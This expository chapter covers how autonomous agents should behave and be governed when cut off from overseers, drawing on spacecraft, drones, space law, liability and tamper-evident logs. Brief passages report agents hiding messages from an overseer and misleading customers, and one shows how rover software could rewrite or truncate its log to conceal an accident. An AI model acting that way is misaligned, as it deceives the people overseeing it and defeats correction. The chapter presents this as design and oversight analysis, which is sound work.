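An agent that gets no answer can stop, continue within its limits, or move to a safe state, a condition chosen in advance where it can wait without doing harm. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* gives nearly the same options for a system whose responsible person is temporarily away. The right choice depends on what happens to the machine and anyone near it while it does nothing.

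| Agent | Stop | Continue within limits | Move to a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls, or hovers until the battery is empty | It finishes its route but misses new warnings | It flies home or lands at a chosen site |
| Spacecraft | It drifts out of position and loses power | It keeps observing, and a fault may spread | It faces the Sun, saves power and listens |
| Software agent in a database | Usually harmless, except in the middle of a change | It may repeat an error thousands of times | It cancels the unfinished change and waits |

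A drone with four rotors can't simply switch off. If it hovers while it waits for the link, the longest it can safely do so is

waiting time = battery time left − flight time home − reserve

A drone that loses contact with 20 minutes of battery, an 8-minute flight home and a 3-minute reserve can wait 9 minutes for the link to return. After that, each minute of waiting makes a crash more likely. Continuing an inspection may be reasonable on a short route over empty land, but the drone's operator cannot warn it if a rescue helicopter enters the area. Flying home is usually the best fallback, unless there is a hill on the direct route.

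A spacecraft has to keep correcting the direction it points so that its solar panels face the Sun and its antenna faces Earth. If its computer acted only with confirmation from Earth, it would stop making these corrections whenever contact was lost. The solar observatory SOHO lost control of its orientation in June 1998 after a series of errors on the ground. Its panels turned edge-on to the Sun, its power failed, its fuel froze, and engineers needed about three months to bring it back to normal operation. Continuing with every planned observation during a loss of contact is also risky, because a leaking thruster could use up the propellant before anyone on Earth noticed.

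The database is the easiest case. An agent moving customer accounts from an old table to a new one in batches can stop between batches, causing only a delay. If it stops in the middle of a batch, it may have deleted an account from the old table without adding it to the new one, and it may hold a lock that keeps other programs out. Database engineers solved this decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent loses contact, the database cancels the open transaction and releases the lock. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a checkpoint that permits, defers or denies each action of a software agent and fails closed, blocking actions when part of the system breaks down. This is a sensible default for software of this sort because a refusal leaves the data unchanged.

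Failing closed is dangerous when a machine that does nothing could fall, freeze or run out of power. Designers can handle the actions that keep a machine safe separately from the rest. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) has robots refuse ordinary actions that fail authorization, but separately authorizes a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or calling for help. B's relay could likewise refuse image files it cannot confirm, but accept one short health report a day from any agent whose key it accepted before the blackout. If A has revoked that agent in the meantime, B will have wasted a few kilobytes.

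### How operators handle a lost link today

After a serious fault, most spacecraft enter safe mode, in which they shut down their instruments and wait for commands. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, when its main computer became overloaded. Controllers lost contact with it for 81 minutes. Each exchange of signals took nine hours, so normal science operations resumed only on July 7. If a similar pause had happened during the flyby, the mission would have missed its only close look at Pluto. Engineers had therefore prepared a different rule for the days of the flyby, under which the spacecraft would restart after a fault and rejoin its schedule without waiting for commands.

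Silence alone can also trigger a response. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, the spacecraft switches to backup equipment, in case its receiver has failed. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week, and the timer switched it to a backup receiver that turned out to be defective. Soon after the spacecraft switched back, the main receiver failed for good, and Voyager 2 has depended on the defective one ever since. Before a conjunction, operators have to set the timer to run longer than the blackout.

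Aviation rules for drones that lose their control link mostly focus on predictability. The European Union's product rules for several classes of small drone (Delegated Regulation 2019/945) require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight with as little effect as possible on others. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can broadcast code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers it has lost its link. Controllers can then keep other aircraft away from its planned route, provided that the drone follows it. In August 2010, a software fault kept a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone from carrying out its return procedure after it lost its link in Maryland. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

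The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it set in June 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026, and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect on January 1, 2032. Drafts of the code require each ship to have an operational envelope, meaning the conditions under which it can operate safely, and "fallback states" for when it can no longer stay within those conditions. They also require a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. A ship that loses its link to shore cannot always meet that last requirement, so its fallback state has to substitute temporarily for the master's intervention. Stopping may be the right fallback in open water but not in a busy channel, where a drifting ship is a hazard.

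US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued on January 25, 2023, sets stricter rules for weapons. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select targets themselves once activated. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications, it must not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The platform may keep flying, and the weapon may still pursue a target the operator chose earlier.

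For autonomous weapons, the directive relies on limits set beforehand. The weapon must complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a link, it can only end the engagement. That is the safe choice for the weapon, but ending the flight might crash an armed aircraft into a village. The same aircraft may therefore need its weapon to fail closed while its flight controls keep operating.

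### Authority that contracts with the evidence

Rules that were sensible on the first day of a blackout can be too permissive by the fifth because conditions have changed. In a November preprint, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes linking an agent's authority to the evidence that it can operate safely. The principal sets the maximum authority, and the agent's actual authority rises and falls within that limit as the evidence changes.

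The proposal separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. Suppose A tested the rovers' driving software in clear air, and a dust storm begins on the fourth day. The test reports are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the conditions outside. At time *t*, only evidence that passes both tests counts:

usable evidence = {*e* : *e* is valid at *t*, and *e* applies to the current conditions}

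A policy sets the agent's limits according to which claims the usable evidence still supports, such as "this rover drives safely without supervision". During a dust storm, the policy might cut a rover's daily driving limit from 100 meters to 10, then restore the old limit when the air clears. The agent's authority may never exceed the ceiling, however good the evidence becomes, and the agent cannot decide for itself that its evidence is sufficient.

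Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading agent. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the simulated market entered a condition that the evidence did not cover, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its earlier authority returned when the market went back to normal. Under a second policy, written for a principal who accepted more risk, the same change cut the limit to $5,000 but left live trading in place. Each change in authority advanced a version number, and the gateway refused an order that it had authorized under the old number.

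These results come from one prototype with scripted changes and a simulated broker. The test did not involve a lost connection, which would change how two parts of the design behave. Requiring a person's approval is a moderate restriction for a trader with colleagues nearby, but during a blackout it amounts to a complete stop. A rover would need intermediate levels that do not depend on a reply, such as slower driving or shorter distances. Also, a component that cannot establish the agent's current authority within a set time must deny the action or have it authorized again online. If the component that calculates authority were on Earth, the rovers would soon stop.

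The calculation could run on the lander, using evidence from local sensors. The rover's authority could then shrink within seconds of the sensors detecting a fault. But if a faulty light sensor reported clear air, the old limit would stay in force, and if evidence expired during the blackout, a healthy rover would lose some of its authority. No such reduction should affect the rover's authority to keep the electronics warm.

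### A mission plan as a legal instrument

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), another November proposal, focuses on the legal standing of the rules. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) registers each AI system as a legal object connected to an identifiable person or organization. The contracts, mandates and orders that govern the system exist both as legal text and as rules that software can evaluate. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock applies those rules and can allow the act, deny it, forward it, or escalate it to the responsible person.

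In the military version, a planner writes a mission plan in the usual format for orders and pairs its paragraphs with machine-readable rules. Each rule specifies a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer's approval gives the plan legal effect and records who set the limits.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rescue drone that is likely to lose its link in the mountains. Before launch, it receives four rules on a separate chip, which checks each maneuver and blocks any that breaks a rule, whether or not the link is up. Two other rules stay on a server, which applies them to the drone's records after it reconnects. If the commander withdraws the mission's authority while the link is down, the withdrawal reaches the drone only when the link returns, and then stops it from acting under the plan. Until then, only the limits in the plan,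 such as its area and period, can end the drone's authority.

AULA therefore leaves the exposure window as long as those limits allow. It adds a record that connects each permission to a legal text and a named officer, which a signed token alone does not provide. Such a plan also needs a rule for what the agent may do after the plan's authority lapses, because a drone that refused every maneuver in midair would crash. Blycha and colleagues present a design but have not yet run the simulations they plan to use to measure how well its safeguards work.

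Blycha and colleagues also consider how the escalation channel can fail because of overloaded or inattentive reviewers, rather than a broken link. Reviewers who receive many requests tire, trust the machine too much, and eventually approve by reflex. Under AULA, the interlock sends the requests, so the agent cannot suppress or avoid them. If too many arrive, the system narrows the agent's scope or requires a second approver. It also records each approval under the reviewer's name. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that none of this ensures that the reviewer thinks carefully.

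A long blackout could cause this failure when contact resumes. If three agents at Mars each save ten questions a day for two weeks, 420 questions will arrive together. A should have the agents discard questions that events have already settled and send the most urgent of the rest first.

### Emergencies outside the rules

Ship's masters faced a similar problem before radio. With a damaged ship and a cargo that was starting to rot, a master in a foreign port could not wait months for the owners' instructions. English law responded with agency of necessity, which allows a person to bind another in an emergency without having received authority to do so. In *The Gratitudine* (1801), the court upheld a master who had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs in Lisbon. Courts generally require that

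1. there was a real emergency,
2. the person could not get instructions in time,
3. the person acted in good faith for the owner's benefit, and
4. the action was reasonable.

Courts enforce the second condition, that the owner could not be reached. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes that was spoiling. It had to compensate the owner because it could have asked him first. Radio and satellite phones have made this condition hard to meet on Earth, and some of a ship's master's old emergency powers now exist by treaty. The 1989 Salvage Convention authorizes a master to sign salvage contracts for the shipowner without having to prove that the owner was out of reach.

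The doctrine does not carry over directly to a machine, because it extends the authority of a person, who can explain the decision afterward and answer for it. Discussing the related rule against passing on delegated authority, Blycha and colleagues note that an AI agent is not an agent in law. The Salvage Convention is a better model, because it grants a defined power in advance. A could similarly write emergency powers into the rover's grant, with conditions that a machine can test.

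Some of the court's conditions are easier to test than others. Sensors can detect a falling temperature or a failing battery. The rover can also detect that it has no link, but an attacker could cause that by jamming, and a conjunction causes it for two weeks even when nothing is wrong. A should therefore require the rover to show that the damage would occur before the next contact window. Good faith cannot be measured, and a hijacked agent could claim any motive. A can list the permitted responses and tell the rover to try the reversible ones first, instead of relying on a general test of reasonableness.

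A third party also needs protection. A merchant in Lisbon could inspect the damaged ship before lending money against its cargo, but B's relay has only the rover's own report that it is in trouble. The emergency grant should therefore be small enough for B to honor without investigating. It might cover one distress message per hour and a single ten-minute extension of relay time. A would agree in advance to pay for both, even if the report turns out to be false.

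### Substitutes for the distant overseer

People near the agent can take over some of the overseer's decisions. On a crewed mission, an astronaut could answer the rover's question about loose sand in seconds. She would need a credential that A issued before the blackout and limited to certain decisions. Without it, the motor controller could not distinguish her approval from anyone else's. A small crew also has other work and needs sleep, so the problem of tired reviewers applies to it. If the agent controls the crew's instruments, the crew may have no independent way to check what it reports.

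Without a crew, A could require several agents to agree. Suppose that three agents each judge a proposed drive, that each is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 percent. Requiring all three to approve reduces the chance of accepting a bad drive to one in a million, but then one mistaken refusal blocks a good drive, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Unanimity suits drilling. It would be a poor rule for turning on a heater.

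The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the agents' errors are independent. If a certain kind of shadow misleads all three agents in 0.5 percent of cases, no vote among them can reduce the error rate below 0.5 percent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The Space Shuttle ran the same software on four computers, and its designers guarded against shared faults by running separately written backup software on a fifth.

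Agents built on the same language model are likely to share more faults than Knight and Leveson's programs did. Blycha and colleagues cite studies in which models scored their own outputs higher and agents exchanged messages hidden from an overseer. They recommend spreading safeguards across different models, mechanisms and organizations. At Mars, B or D could run one of the three judges, but a rule requiring all three judges would then stop the rover whenever any judge was out of radio range.

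An independent monitor does less than a second agent. It leaves the planning to the agent, checks a few measurable limits, and takes over when the agent is about to cross one. The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16 fighters since 2014. It calculates the aircraft's path, pulls up if a collision with the ground is imminent, and then returns control to the pilot. Because its task is narrow, engineers can test a monitor much more thoroughly than a language model. The monitor should have its own sensors where possible, since a false position reading would mislead both it and the agent if they shared a source.

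AULA includes a monitor that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. The monitor may narrow an agent's authority or require further approval, but it may never grant more than the legal instruments allow, so a faulty monitor cannot expand the agent's authority beyond them. The instruments also limit how far the monitor may narrow that authority, because an unjustified refusal could put the principal in breach of a contract. At Mars, such a refusal could strand a healthy rover until the blackout ended.

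### Cases nobody foresaw

All these arrangements depend on someone having foreseen the situation, at least in outline. Rules can forbid known dangers but cannot cover facts their author never considered. Blycha and colleagues raise this objection to their own design. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that AI systems often push anything left out of their objective to an extreme. In an example they take from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, an agent runs a profitable online business by dubious means. A limit on the value of each sale and a list of approved customers would not stop it from misleading those customers about prices.

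One reply is that setting rules in advance is itself an exercise of judgment. Blycha and colleagues compare it to an investor deciding at what prices to buy and sell shares. A later trade at those prices can fairly be attributed to her, even though she did not approve it at the time. Organizations have long directed large workforces similarly, by giving people authority within limits. But employees can recognize when an instruction no longer makes sense, and much of the objection concerns whether an AI agent can do the same.

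AULA therefore adds checks for cases that fixed rules miss. A language model can compare an act with a broad standard, such as "do not mislead customers", and refer doubtful cases to a person. The system can also narrow an agent's authority when its behavior departs from its usual pattern, even if it has broken no rule. People or courts later examine anything these checks miss. During a blackout, only the narrowing works as intended, because no one can answer a referral and a later review cannot undo an irreversible act, such as draining a propellant tank.

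Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, takes the objection further for language-model agents that combine battlefield data and manage military operations. Such an agent decides which sensor to consult and how to reconcile conflicting reports. Given the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it would set its own subgoals and reorder them as events unfolded. A communications blackout might lead it to drop some goals and invent others. The agent has already interpreted the facts by the time a human rule is applied to them. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents cannot justifiably be used in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions.

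Her conclusion concerns a subset of military uses, but the same difficulty arises on a small scale at Mars. A rule against crossing loose sand protects the rover only if something correctly identifies loose sand. If the survey agent identifies it, the agent can break the rule by misreading a photograph. A can instead give the task to a simple program that measures wheel slip. This works for sand but not for a vaguer instruction such as "avoid ground of scientific value".

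This is a strong reason to give an agent less to do when nobody can answer it, as NASA does before each conjunction. Little is lost when the work can wait two weeks, as A's drilling can. A drone searching for people after an avalanche can't wait. If it finds a survivor just outside its permitted area, a rule that turns it back may be as harmful as one that lets it wander. Its commander might allow it to cross the boundary by a few hundred meters, within a fixed band of altitudes, only to reach an apparent survivor, and accept that it will sometimes mistake a warm rock for a person.

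## Supervision, liability and the records they depend on

On April 18, six days into the blackout, rover 2 drives into a mast of agency D's weather station and breaks it. Agency A has known since the first day that the rover is faulty, but it cannot reach the rover. D wants to know whether anyone was supervising the machine and who will pay for the mast. Treaties from the 1960s and 1970s supply part of the answer, and the rest depends on what the machines at Mars recorded.

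### What the Outer Space Treaty asks of states

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Under general international law, by contrast, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people it directs, but seldom for private companies. Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities by "the appropriate State". Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it.

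A and D are government agencies, so their states are directly responsible for them. B and C are companies, so the supervision clause applies to their relays.

In his 2025 article *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk traces Article VI to a time when only a few states could reach space and their experts were presumed to know more than any company they supervised. He questions whether state experts still know more, now that private companies hire so many of the best engineers. He also finds that Article VIII matters mainly for crewed missions, and that for an uncrewed craft, a state achieves more by regulating the operators on its own territory who send the commands. That approach fails during a blackout, when B's government can still give orders to B's engineers but the engineers cannot send them to the relay.

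### Whether a craft out of contact breaches the treaty

A critic could argue that a company's machine must not act alone in space at all:

1. Article VI requires continuing supervision of a company's activities in space.
2. Supervising a machine means being able to see what it does and to stop it.
3. "Continuing" means without interruption.
4. During a blackout, nobody on Earth can stop the machine.
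5. A state that lets a company's machine choose its own actions during a blackout therefore breaches Article VI.

A similar argument is that Article VIII requires the registering state to keep control of its craft, which it cannot do if the craft cannot receive commands.

If supervision lapsed whenever contact did, as the third premise implies, states would have been in breach for decades over many commercial satellites. A satellite in low orbit is typically in view of a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. "Continuing" can just as well mean that the state's duty lasts for the whole mission rather than ending when it issues a license.

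The second premise is also open to doubt, because the treaty refers to supervising a company's activities, not each movement of its machines. State practice supports this looser reading. According to von der Dunk, all national space laws include some form of license with conditions on the safe use of technology, and states then monitor the companies they have licensed. B's government could therefore supervise the relay by reviewing its design, approving its rules for the blackout and inspecting its records afterward. But von der Dunk expects monitoring to concentrate on how well an operator can control its craft remotely. Inspectors would learn little about a relay built to work without commands if they checked only that, so they would also have to examine its rules for working alone.

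The argument from Article VIII has a similar weakness. "Control" may mean legal authority over the craft rather than a working radio link. A satellite whose receiver fails stays on its state's registry, and nobody supposes the failure frees it from that state's law.

Another reply is that the treaty binds states, so a company that ignores its supervisors breaks its license or its national law, not Article VI. Some deny that the article binds private companies directly. The American space lawyer Laura Montgomery told Congress in 2017 that it does not do so in the United States unless Congress legislates. This argument may protect a company in its national courts, but other states can still hold the company's government responsible.

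Negotiators on autonomous weapons disagree in much the same way about "meaningful human control". *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group report from the International Institute of Space Law, describes the two extremes. One state might require a person to supervise the weapon throughout, while another might consider responsible programming sufficient.

Intermittent supervision can therefore count as supervision, and the argument for a breach fails as a general claim. The argument is stronger if B's government licensed the relay without asking what it would do in a blackout, and never checked what it had done. In that case the government would have authorized the relay but hardly supervised it.

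### Consultation and licensing

Article IX also causes trouble, even when the link is up. It requires "appropriate international consultations" before an activity that could harmfully interfere with someone else's. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) points out that this assumes there is enough time to talk. Automated satellites now change course within moments to avoid a collision, and SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of such maneuvers in the first half of 2024. In 2021, China's space station had to move twice to avoid Starlink satellites, and a Chinese source questioned whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's reaction.

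Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, wants the machines to consult one another directly. He would also use existing licensing to make operators disclose how far they rely on autonomy. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reentries, and the Federal Communications Commission allocates radio frequencies. Before launch, when a supervisor has the most influence, either agency could ask how a craft would behave out of contact. But such a license is an indirect way to govern what a machine decides years later on another planet.

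### Which state has to supervise

The treaty does not define "the appropriate State". Most scholars think it includes at least the state with jurisdiction over the space object, usually the one that registered it. The meaning of "national activities" is also disputed. Von der Dunk reports general agreement that the term covers activities by a state's nationals or from its territory, but the International Institute of Space Law working group calls its scope unsettled.

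AI adds candidates. The group imagines a communications satellite whose operator is in one country, while a company in a second country developed and maintains its AI. The cloud server is in a third country and the data center in a fourth. One member argued that the developer's state could be responsible, since perhaps only that state can supervise maintenance and updates. Other members would hold the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite responsible. They could not agree, and the report leaves the question open. (It is a contribution to the debate, not a formal position of the institute.)

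Part of the disagreement is about whether writing AI software for a spacecraft is a space activity. One view is that the work has the same status as the activity it supports, so writing software to steer a satellite is a space activity if operating the satellite is. The opposing view is that a navigation program is a component, like a solar panel, and nobody treats the panel's manufacturer as a space operator.

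A blackout weakens the case for supervision by the developer's state, because the developer cannot send updates either. But the developer's earlier work may explain the rover's behavior better than anything A did. A practical solution is for A's government to supervise the whole mission and require the developer, by contract, to provide its test results and report known faults.

### Who pays for damage in space

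Article VII of the treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972 make the "launching State" liable for damage. The term covers any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states may qualify, and the victim may claim the full amount from any of them. Selling a satellite in orbit doesn't change its launching states. AI therefore seldom makes it hard to find a state to claim against.

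Under the Convention, liability is absolute if a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, so the victim has to prove only the damage and which object caused it. Anywhere else, a launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. Von der Dunk explains the difference by what each victim could be expected to prove, because people on the ground might lack the technology to find out what went wrong, whereas two space operators were technical equals.

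The broken mast is property on Mars, so D's government must prove fault, which the Convention does not define. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) says the drafters deliberately left out a standard of care because accidents in space seemed unlikely and debating the standard would have delayed the treaty. Nobody has settled the matter since. When the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 destroyed the American satellite Iridium 33 in 2009, neither country brought a formal claim under the Convention.

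### Why fault is hard to prove

Even without AI, a claimant has to reconstruct an event that nobody saw, using evidence that the other side may hold. An agent that makes its own choices can also make carelessness harder to prove. Suppose the survey agent assigned the route, rover 2's model misread the mast as a shadow, and a conventional program carried out the drive. No person chose to hit the mast, and A may argue that it was not careless because it could not have predicted the model's mistake.

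The International Institute of Space Law working group gives a similar example, in which a collision-avoidance system misreads sensor data and steers one satellite into another. The fault might lie in the programming, the testing or the decision to deploy the system, rather than in anything the state did. It is also unclear whether the launching state is responsible for the mistakes of a developer abroad.

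People may be liable for an agent's choice even if they could not have predicted it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The Post Office, whose workers had left the lamp unattended, was liable because burns from such a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. National negligence law does not govern claims between states, but a tribunal could reason in the same way. On that reasoning, A need only have foreseen that a rover driving alone for two weeks might hit something, not that it would mistake this mast for a shadow.

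D's government would then examine what A did while it still had a choice:

- *Before launch.* Did A test the driving software with low sun and long shadows?
- *Before the blackout.* Why did A let the rover drive until April 26 without an independent monitor?
- *On the first day of the blackout.* A saw the fault and revoked the grant. It could do no more, so this is poor evidence of fault.

During a blackout, fault therefore depends mostly on earlier decisions. This helps D in one respect, because A's test reports and approvals were written by people and are on Earth. But those records may show that A took reasonable care, in which case D gets nothing under the Convention even though the rover hit the mast.

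The Convention covers only death, injury and damage to property, so B would have to rely on its contract with A to recover the cost of carrying a faulty rover's useless pictures. Li also points out a gap in joint missions, because the Convention does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals. If a private company from A's country had owned the mast, the company would have to rely on national law or a contract.

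### Proposals for reform

Several authors want to change these rules for AI. Nobody has adopted the proposals below.

| | Damage in space | Damage on Earth or to aircraft | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability Convention today | Fault, undefined | Absolute liability | Launching states |
| Li | Fault, with standards of care that depend on the AI's level of autonomy | Absolute liability only if the AI lacked proper certification, otherwise fault | Launching states, including states and companies that procure or control the AI |
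| Ormsbee | Fault, with a "reasonable person" standard, and covering later damage from debris | No change proposed | The state whose operator's system caused the collision |
| International Institute of Space Law working group | Strict liability, on the model of air travel | Strict liability | Operators with compulsory insurance, then an international fund |

Li and the working group take opposite approaches to liability. Li thinks it may be unfair to hold a state absolutely liable for a choice that nobody could predict. He would keep today's rule until certification standards exist, then replace it with a test of how well the state checked the AI. Under the working group's model, a claimant would have to prove only the incident and its link to the damage, although the operator could pay less if the claimant's own negligence contributed.

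Strict liability has a clear advantage for agents out of contact, because D would not have to reconstruct why the rover turned left. It also puts the cost on the party that decided to let the machine work alone. Its drawback is that a careful operator pays as much per accident as a careless one, unless insurers charge the careless one more. Insurers have few accidents on which to base that price.

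Another problem with Li's sliding standard of care, which would be stricter for systems that people can hardly override, is that a rover's level of autonomy changes with the link. In an ordinary week, A can correct the rover within a couple of hours, but during a conjunction A cannot reach it, even though its software is the same. A certificate would therefore have to state the longest period without contact for which it is valid.

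The working group disagreed about how new the problem is. Some members would treat an AI malfunction like any other software fault under existing product liability law, whether the cause was bad code, poor training data or radiation. Others think that systems which learn and adapt go beyond what that law covers. The group recommends contracts that make operators responsible for risks during a mission and developers responsible for defects in design or updates. This is sensible for A and its supplier, but D is not a party to their contract.

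### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

On Earth, the most detailed rule on overseeing AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively throughout their use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type.

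Most AI agents are AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and uses in eight listed areas. A Mars rover would probably not qualify, but an agent that acts as a safety component in a power network could. A storm could cut that agent off from its control room for days.

Read strictly, Article 14 would forbid such an agent to keep working, because it would be in use while nobody could oversee it. A looser reading is possible because the article concerns how a provider designs the system, not whether someone is watching at every moment, and requires oversight "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a local technician with a stop switch is enough, or that the system may run alone for six hours if it then shuts down safely. An automatic monitor alone would be harder to defend, because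 the article requires oversight by people.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies a gap between the duties of providers and those of the organizations that use their systems. Providers must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for these organizations to take. The organizations have only a general duty to follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. On the paper's reading, nothing clearly obliges them to implement complex oversight measures. The provider of the power network's agent might specify a technician on site, and the network company might never send one.

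They also doubt that stop buttons and rollbacks suit agents, even connected ones. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm in a way that nobody listed. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. An agent may also act too fast for a person to follow, or divide its work among sub-agents. Oversight also costs money, and enough of it removes the reason for using an agent. These are legal and conceptual arguments, not test results, but the broken mast illustrates the point about rollbacks, since restoring rover 2's software to its April 17 state would not repair the mast.

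Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should expand regulators' technical expertise and operational capacity as well as refine the rules. One approach they suggest is to rely less on periodic reports, which may be out of date by the time anyone reads them, and more on continuous monitoring of how agents behave in practice. Nobody can monitor an agent this way during a blackout, so the nearest substitute is a complete record that the agent cannot rewrite before contact resumes.

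### A record that shows alteration

The International Institute of Space Law working group recommends decision logs and clear chains of command for autonomous systems. An ordinary log file proves little, because whoever controls the computer can edit it. A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of everything before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || entry *i*)

The rover signs each new hash with its private key. If anyone changes an early entry, every hash after it changes too.

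Real chains use a function such as SHA-256 to hash the whole entry, including its time and text. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example hashes only the number in each entry. It starts with the value 5, and for each entry it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the number, and keeps the last three digits. A's rules tell rover 2 to stop if its wheels slip by more than 30 percent. On the morning of the accident, the rover records a slip of 42 percent and keeps driving. Somebody later changes the 42 to 12.

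| Entry | Number | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, drove east (meters) | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| 10:20, wheel slip (percent) | 42, changed to 12 | 567 | 537 |
| 10:35, drove east (meters) | 25 | 994 | 784 |
| 10:50, impacts detected | 1 | 959 | 489 |

An investigator who holds the original final value, 959, recomputes the chain and gets 489, which shows that someone has altered the record. With this toy rule, a forger could hide the change by also altering the third entry to 235 meters, which brings the value back to 994. With SHA-256, finding such a compensating change is infeasible in practice.

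A hash chain can reveal changes to what the rover wrote, but not whether the record was true or complete in the first place. Suppose the rover drove another ten meters at 10:40 and never recorded it. The entries would still be 40, 42, 25 and 1, the final value would still be 959, and the record would pass. Or suppose the slip sensor was broken and reported 12 percent when the true figure was 42. The original chain would then end in 489 and pass every check, despite the false reading.

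Running totals can make omissions from a log harder to hide. If each entry in a rover's log also gave the total number of wheel turns since landing, ten meters of unreported driving would show up at the next entry. A second sensor can expose a false reading, provided the two sensors do not share a fault. Neither method helps if a hijacked agent can invent the readings, so the sensors and the log should feed a separate recorder that the language model cannot write to directly.

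### Receipts from the other party

The investigator needed the original final value. If only the rover has it, the rover's software can change the 42 to 12, recompute the later values and sign them again with its own key, producing a new chain that is also consistent. The software could also drop the last entry, leaving a valid record that ends at 994 with no mention of the impact.

To prevent this, the rover includes its latest chain value whenever it sends data, and B's relay signs a receipt stating what it received, from whom and when. If the relay signed a receipt for 959 at 11:02, the rover cannot later present a chain that ends in 489 or 994 without contradicting that receipt. The rover can still rewrite anything it has recorded since its last receipt, which is at most an hour of history if receipts are hourly. Receipts work during the blackout because they need only the relay and the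 rover.

Receipts also settle disputes about the service. The relay keeps the rover's signed request and the rover keeps the relay's receipt, so A cannot deny that its rover asked for ten images to go to Earth, and B cannot deny having accepted them. But one side has to sign first, and the relay could take the images and never send the receipt. The rover can limit the loss by withholding the next batch until the receipt for the last one arrives.

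Receipts cover only what passes between the parties. B's relay can confirm that it received ten images at 11:02, but not that the rover drove 25 meters. If the rover and the relay collude, or the same attacker controls both, they can sign the same false record. D's weather station would be a better witness to the accident than the relay, because it is nearby and its owner has no reason to protect A.

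### Evidence of order and time without Earth

A hash chain also establishes order. The third entry contains the hash of the second, so nobody could have computed the third before the second existed. If the rover also records the relay's receipts in its chain, and the relay records the rover's hash values in its own, an investigator can order many events across both machines without trusting either clock.

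To date an entry, an investigator needs evidence of the earliest and latest times it could have been written. Suppose that at 10:15 the relay broadcasts a new epoch marker, like those used in remote attestation, and the rover includes it in the 10:20 entry. The rover must then have written that entry and all later ones after 10:15. The receipt for 959 shows that the whole chain existed by 11:02. The rover therefore recorded the impact within those 47 minutes, by the relay's clock. The impact itself could have happened earlier, because a rover that hit the mast at 9:00 and did not record the impact until 10:50 would produce the same evidence.

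Without a relay in range, the rover might have to prove by itself how much time has passed. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) describes a method designed to prove that a person typed a document. A protected part of the processor records a checkpoint every 30 seconds, which would produce 40,320 checkpoints over a two-week blackout. Each checkpoint includes the result of a slow calculation that starts from the previous result, so splitting the work among many computers does not speed it up. The first calculation starts from a random number that the verifier sent before contact broke off. A long unbroken chain is then evidence that a certain amount of time has passed, even without a trusted clock.

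If the protected program crashes, it can resume from its last stored checkpoint. It adds a marker giving the length of the gap. The longer the gap, the less the verifier trusts the record. In tests on Intel hardware, recovery took less than 200 milliseconds. In simulations of random crashes, the system was collecting evidence more than 99.5 percent of the time.

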